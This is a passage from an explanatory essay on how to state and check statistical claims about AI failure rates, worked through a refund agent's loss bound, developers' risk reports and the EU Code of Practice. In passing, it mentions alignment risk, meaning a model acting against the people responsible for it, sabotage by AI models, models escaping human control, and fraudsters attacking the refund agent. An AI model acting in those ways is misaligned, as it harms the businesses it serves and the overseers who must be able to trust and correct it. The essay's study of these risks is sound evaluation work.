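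The third step lets RoMA estimate very small probabilities from few tests. Suppose the scores for 1,000 copies average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure. If none of the copies fails, the zero-failure method would give an upper bound of 0.3%. Assuming the scores follow a normal curve gives a probability of about one in a billion, which is 3 million times smaller, because the failure threshold is six standard deviations above the average.

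A thousand copies are too few to confirm that the curve holds so far from its centre. If one glare pattern in a million blinds the network completely, the sample will miss it 99.9% of the time, and the true failure rate will be a thousand times the calculated one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method could certify an unsafe system if the sampling misses a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

In two checks of RoMA's accuracy, its results on small aviation networks were within 1% of the exact probabilities. Its results on a language model given text with random typing errors were within 0.17 percentage points. That is good accuracy for failure rates of a few percent, but an error of 0.17 points is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

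The scores of language models often fail the normality test when the text contains such errors, even after the transformation, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores become normal, or checking every possible input, which is feasible only in very small cases. Narrowing the range would be risky for the refund agent, because customers would still send messages the certificate doesn't cover.

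In their main example, a car's braking system has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. They divide the limit of one failure in a billion hours among these three conditions. They report no measured failure rates, describe the example as a proof of concept, and leave a test on a real system to future work.

The test as they describe it would also be impossible to run. The margin of error in gRoMA comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and Levy and Perl note that a developer can use it to calculate the required sample size in advance. For a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, that size is

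ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images,

even if every measured failure rate is zero. Counting failures directly would take about 4.6 billion independent trials, which is far fewer but still a huge test.

The certificate excludes malicious attacks because RoMA models failures as random accidents, as aviation engineers do when they calculate failure rates. That assumption may be reasonable for a scratched lens, but not for fraud, which is deliberate.

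Levy and Perl's first step follows aviation, where authorities publicly state a limit before anyone builds the product. Their second step departs from aviation practice, because aviation never verified that limit by testing software. Butler and Finelli's argument applies to neural networks as much as to ordinary programs.

Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter (2023) make a more workable proposal in *Functional Trustworthiness of AI Systems by Statistically Valid Testing*. They criticise the draft AI Act and its technical standards for treating real guarantees of performance as unrealistic. They want every assessment to include a definition of the domain in which the product will operate, precise enough for a tester to draw samples from it; minimum performance requirements based on the risk; and a test on independent random samples from that domain.

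This method is close to what the IDx-DR trial did, and it doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. But a few thousand tests can't establish a limit of one in a billion, so a regulator using this method would have to choose limits that testing can establish or find other evidence for stricter ones.

For the refund agent, "customer service" is too vague a domain to sample from. A better domain is "text conversations with logged-in customers about orders from the past 90 days", because the retailer can draw them at random from its logs and program the website to send all other conversations to a person. But fraudsters can log in too, and they can change what they write after the retailer has drawn its sample.

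## What would a complete claim have to contain?

A domain that a tester can sample from is one part of a checkable claim. "Losses will not exceed $500,000 a year, with 95% confidence" omits most of the other parts. A complete claim would have fourteen, and each line below explains what goes wrong when one is missing.

1. Product version and settings: the vendor can change the model after the test and keep quoting the old result.
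2. The failure, and who bears the loss: the vendor and the retailer can count different events and both be right.
3. Period and exposure: nobody can turn a failure rate into a yearly loss.
4. Population of uses: a result from simple conversations can pass for a result about all of them.
5. Attacker class and budget: a product that resisted amateurs appears to resist professionals.
6. The grader and its sensitivity: every failure the grader missed counts as a success.
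7. A test plan fixed in advance: the vendor can run ten tests and publish the best.
8. Trials, failures and their dependence: 25 rewordings of one scenario look like 25 independent trials.
9. The confidence level and how the claim divides it: three limits that each hold with 95% confidence may hold together with only 85%.
10. The link from test to use: the bound applies to the test conversations and nothing else.
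11. Loss ceiling and common causes: one huge mistake, or one fault repeated thousands of times, can exceed the stated loss.
12. Exclusions: the buyer discovers them after a loss.
13. Monitoring, expiry and withdrawal: people go on relying on a claim about a product that no longer exists.
14. Who checked it: the buyer has only the vendor's word for the other thirteen.

Settings include more than the model's name. Zhao and colleagues treat request batching on the server as part of an agent's declared configuration, because batching can change the outputs.

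Exposure is easy to overlook because lists of failures look informative without it. But ten forbidden refunds would be a poor record over 10,000 conversations and a good one over 10 million. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) consolidates 487 public disclosures about AI agents into separate records, each checked by a second person. It can show which kinds of failure have been disclosed, but it cannot give a failure rate, because the reports don't include how many agents ran without incident.

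Other published lists overlap with this one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each report describe the agent's tools, memory and degree of autonomy, the attackers it might face, and the conditions under which the operator would take it out of service. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that testers call their results an "observed rate", keep the word "probability" for calibrated estimates, and add an explicit safety margin when they extrapolate to real use.

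The last item is a problem when the evidence is confidential, as the refund agent's customer conversations would be. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Researchers would list their safety claims and let a panel of five to seven people review any sensitive evidence in private. One qualified reviewer would be enough for material that is proprietary but not dangerous. If a private review is impossible, the researchers could mention the evidence as context but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. A retailer could apply the same rule to its vendor and not count evidence towards the bound if nobody outside the vendor has seen it.

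### The corrected claim for the refund agent

The $500,000 figure came from a random sample of 3,000 conversations, none of which contained a forbidden refund. The calculation allotted the whole 5% chance of error to sampling, and assumed that the grader misses nothing and that next year's conversations will resemble last month's.

Suppose the retailer instead allows a 3% chance of error for sampling, 1% for the grader's sensitivity and 1% for the link from the sample to future use. It assumes that the sensitivity is at least 80% and that no kind of conversation will be more than w = 1.5 times as common in future use as in the sample.

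| Step | Bound on the failure rate | Highest expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only, with the full 5% | 0.100% | $0.50 million |
| Sampling with 3% | 0.117% | $0.58 million |
| Divide by a sensitivity of 0.8 | 0.146% | $0.73 million |
| Multiply by w = 1.5 | 0.219% | $1.10 million |

In one line, the calculation is

1,000,000 × $500 × [1 − 0.03^(1/3000)] × 1.5 / 0.8 ≈ $1.10 million.

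The complete claim could then read as follows:

> The claim concerns version 4 of the refund agent, with the model, instructions, tools and server settings in the attached list. From 1 November 2026 to 31 October 2027, the agent will handle at most 1,000,000 text conversations with logged-in customers about orders from the previous 90 days. A failure is a refund that the retailer's written policy forbids, and the retailer bears the loss. With 95% confidence, the retailer's expected loss from failures in this period is at most $1.10 million. The evidence is a random sample of 3,000 September conversations, drawn by the retailer under a preregistered plan, in which the grader found no failures. The 5% chance of error consists of 3% for sampling, 1% for the grader's sensitivity (at least 80%) and 1% for changes in the mix of conversations (w at most 1.5). The payment system rejects refunds above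 $500 in one conversation and stops all refunds after $25,000 in a day, so forbidden refunds cannot cost more than $9.1 million in the period. The $1.10 million bound covers only the kinds of attack present in September, at up to 1.5 times their September share. It excludes new kinds of attack, faults that arise after September, promises the agent makes outside the payment system, and harm to customers whose valid refunds it refuses. The retailer will grade one conversation in ten and will withdraw the claim if the monitor raises an alarm, the vendor changes the version, or any assumption above fails. An auditor with no stake in the sale has checked the sampling, the grading and the payment limits.

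A buyer can recalculate every figure in this claim and dispute any assumption separately. For example, they can calculate that one forbidden refund in the sample would have raised the bound to about $1.67 million.

The 80% sensitivity needs its own test. The retailer could give the grader 100 known forbidden refunds, mixed in with permitted ones. If the grader catches at least 90, its sensitivity is at least 80% with 99% confidence. Catching 21 out of 21 would support the same limit. The known cases have to resemble the failures that occur in real use.

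### Why the errors add up

The calculation can go wrong only if at least one of its three inputs is wrong. Call these errors A, B and C. Probability theory limits the chance that at least one occurs:

Pr(A or B or C) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B) + Pr(C) = 3% + 1% + 1% = 5%.

This is the union bound. It holds however the errors are related, so the retailer doesn't need to know whether the grader is also likely to be wrong in a month when the sampler is. Assuming that the three errors are independent would lower the total only to 4.93%.

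Dividing the allowance also adds little to the bound. The sampling bound depends on the logarithm of the allowed error, so reducing that error from 5% to 3% raises the bound by only 17%, and reducing it to 1% would raise the bound by 54%. Most of the increase from $0.50 million to $1.10 million comes from the grader and the link. The retailer could bring the figure back down to $0.50 million with about 6,600 clean conversations instead of 3,000. It has to choose the division before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever division gives the lowest bound.

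The 1% for the link is the weakest number in the claim. The other two percentages come from random samples and known test cases, but nobody can learn from a September sample how customers will behave in June. Supporting the 1% as a frequency would require a record of earlier periods. If w had stayed below 1.5 in 99 comparable periods, the chance of it reaching 1.5 in the next one would be at most 1 in 100, provided that the next period is like the others. With monthly periods, that record would take more than eight years to collect.

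In practice the 1% is a judgement, so adding it to two frequencies gives a total that is part judgement and part frequency. It is more honest to state the link as a condition, as in "if w is at most 1.5, the expected loss is at most $1.01 million, with 95% confidence". This bound uses the spare 1% for sampling. A buyer who thinks w could reach 3 can double the dollar figure.

### What the corrected claim still leaves out

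The $1.10 million limits an average, and only the payment limits cap the loss in a single year.

Faults that arise after September are the most serious exclusion. An update to the order database could make the agent misread delivery dates for every customer, and the sample wouldn't reveal it. The payment limits make even this risk manageable. If the retailer gives such a fault a 5% chance of occurring during the year and counts it at the full $9.1 million, the expected loss rises by about $456,000, to $1.55 million. The 5% is another judgement, unlike the $9.1 million. Without the daily limit, the same 5% chance would add $25 million to the expected loss.

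New attacks are similar. A fraudster who finds a reliable method in December can collect $500 at a time until the monitor or the daily limit stops the refunds. If the retailer wants a figure for this risk, it needs a separate claim that names an attacker and a budget and is supported by evidence from whole attack campaigns.

### Kaur's template and the developers' disclosures

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a test that found no harmful outputs. The laboratory would fill it in once for each model and category of harm. The fields include the unit of a trial, the exact number of trials and failures, how related the trials were, the upper confidence bound, and how often the same procedure finds the fault in a model known to have it.

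One field states the strongest claim that the test supports. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. It takes 458 prompts without a harmful answer to make a 1% failure rate ten times less likely relative to a 0.5% rate, so the laboratory may make that claim. For harms that occur about once in 10,000 prompts, it may claim only the upper bound on the failure rate.

The last field is for harms too rare to test in this way. If one possible rate of harm is double another and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result with a budget of 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one. Kaur wants the laboratory to admit this and name the other evidence it relies on, instead of running a larger benchmark that still can't settle the question.

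Kaur says laboratories already hold all the data the template requires. They do hold the counts, but a laboratory without positive controls can't fill in its procedure's success rates. The template also has no fields for exposure, money, a loss ceiling or an expiry date, so it would supply only the failure-rate part of the refund agent's claim, and the retailer would have to add the rest.

Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents described how related the trials were. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review is weak evidence of current practice. Anthropic, for instance, reported its July 2026 browser tests in enough detail to calculate a bound.

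### Risk ratings in words

For some risks, developers publish a verbal rating instead of a rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Alignment risk is, roughly, the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, cites the same rating for the more capable Claude Fable 5 and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

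Anthropic's ratings combine a level with a comparison. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes the rating for that model as very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Anthropic used nearly the same words for Opus 5.

Neither half of this wording sets a limit on the risk. A rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million would fit it, and so might a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because "very low" has no defined upper limit. The wording also leaves out a period, an amount of use and a confidence level. The comparison is useful as an admission that risk has gone up, but like a percentage reduction after a fix, it doesn't give the level that remains.

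Anthropic didn't necessarily need to give its risk rating as a percentage. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, makes its argument about sabotage by an AI model in numbered claims, including one about what to expect given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and another about what testers found before release. These claims are reasons for a belief, and a count of trials and failures couldn't summarise them, so a percentage would look more exact without containing more evidence.

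The absence of disasters doesn't supply the missing number either. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, and that a record without a major disaster is only modest evidence against this. The zero-failure formula supports the second point: three years without a catastrophe, counted as three independent trials, give a 95% upper confidence bound of 63% on the yearly chance of one. Even that bound is optimistic, because it assumes the yearly risk is constant while the models change every few months.

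A developer could make a verbal rating more useful without using statistics. It could define each level, for example by the safeguards that level would trigger, and list the observations that would lead it to raise the rating.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for something close to the second addition. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the AI Act. When it was published in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety section as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

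That part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to models that pose "systemic" risks, such as escaping human control or helping people carry out chemical attacks. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. It does not cover products that other companies build with these models, so it does not apply to the refund agent, even if it applies to the model inside the agent.

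Companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate may be entirely in words. The chapter gives three examples of acceptable formats: a single word such as "moderate"; a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact"; and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Only the third could support a bound on loss, and even it doesn't require a confidence level.

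Each company also decides how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must then add a safety margin that allows for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of what it can do, that similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past, and that attackers get around the safeguards.

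These are sensible reasons for a margin, and some of them match the corrections in the refund agent's claim. Tests that fail to bring out a dangerous ability are like a grader that misses failures, and changes after the assessment are like a shift in the mix of conversations. But the chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a company could satisfy the code's wording with a margin that nobody outside the company can measure. The refund agent's margin is a factor of 2.2 ($1.10 million divided by $0.50 million), and a reader can see how much each correction contributes to it.

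On other items in the list, the chapter is more specific:

- Reports to the EU's AI Office must describe the model versions on the market and include the standing instructions that the company gives the model.
- Testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model.
- For protection against theft of the model, the chapter describes an outside attacker in numbers: a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million.
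- A company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs.
- For its most capable models, a company must also update the report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, for example because the model hasn't changed.

Companies must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples show a reader what a test looked like, but they can't confirm a failure rate, because five samples with no failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

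A company could therefore follow the chapter closely and publish most of the fourteen items without stating a bound. It would still be missing the items needed to calculate one: the trials and failures, the dependence among them, the confidence level, and the loss.

### Safety cases and evidence without a number

Some of the evidence about the refund agent doesn't give a failure rate either, because it doesn't come from a random sample. For example, the $500 limit depends on a few lines of code in the payment system. An engineer can read the code, check who has permission to change it, and try to push a larger refund through.

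A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, can include both kinds of evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one whose main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it, that the system would not make people who use conventional cyberattacks more dangerous and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. Each narrower claim divides further until the argument reaches evidence that someone can inspect.

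For the refund agent, the main claim would be the $1.10 million bound and the $9.1 million ceiling. The sample and the grader's test would support the bound. The code review would support the ceiling, and a contract requiring the vendor to announce changes would support the claim that the tested version is the one in use. Critics would then look for reasons a step might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. One defeater would be a second route to the bank, such as a gift-card system that the payment limits don't cover. Finding such a route would refute the ceiling, whatever the sample showed. Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company to join this search, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

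Safety engineers disagree about whether to attach an overall confidence figure to such an argument. Barrett and colleagues give several reasons to do so: a figure would show which doubts matter most, help a developer decide when it has done enough work, and allow comparisons between arguments. Other industries can partly avoid the question because standards set how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but no such standard exists for the most advanced AI models.

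Their own attempt shows the difficulty. They took a fragment of the cyber argument with only seven components and asked how sure one would have to be of each to reach 95% confidence overall. They used two methods:

- The "sum of doubts" adds the chances that each component is wrong, as the union bound does. Seven equal doubts that total 5% are about 0.7% each.
- The "product" method multiplies the confidence in each component, as if they were independent. The seventh root of 0.95 is 0.993.

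Both methods require 99.3% confidence in every component. With 95% confidence in each, the product method gives only 70% overall, and the sum of doubts guarantees only 65%. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for judgements about the future, and a full safety case, with many more components, to be harder still.

They note that every step in their fragment must hold. Separate arguments for the same claim could support it better. The retailer could support its loss bound with both the conversation sample and a check of sampled refunds against warehouse records. Both pieces of evidence would then have to be misleading for the claim to fail. How much the second one helps depends on whether both could be misleading for the same reason, such as relying on the same incomplete list of forbidden refunds.

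The figures for single components are also hard to reproduce, because they depend on expert judgement. Barrett and colleagues suggest having AI models play the experts and revise their estimates over several rounds, a process anyone could repeat. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, however, and in the cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues, simulated experts sometimes disagreed widely with human ones. There is no settled method for combining the figures either, and papers such as *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) are still developing one.

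Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method Barrett and colleagues apply, suggest that anyone who wants to defend a probability should make it part of the claim and build the argument to justify it. The refund agent's claim does this with its 95%, which covers the sampling, the grader and the link. The payment limits and the vendor's promise remain conditions that an auditor can confirm or refute. The retailer could instead assign a 1% doubt to each of four such conditions, lowering its overall confidence from 95% to 91%, but it would have no way to measure whether 1% was right. A buyer also learns more from the list of conditions than from the 91%.

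Kaur suggests a check for safety cases that state an overall confidence level. Each piece of evidence can shift the odds by only a limited amount, so a safety case is unsound if its stated confidence is higher than all its evidence could support. Suppose the retailer starts with even odds between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. If the grader misses no failures, 3,000 clean conversations shift the odds about 4.5-fold towards the lower rate, leaving the retailer 82% sure of it. To be 99% sure, the retailer would need other evidence that shifts the odds another 22-fold. Kaur has not worked out how to calculate such a limit for a code review or an interview, and is not confident that the idea will work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative argument.
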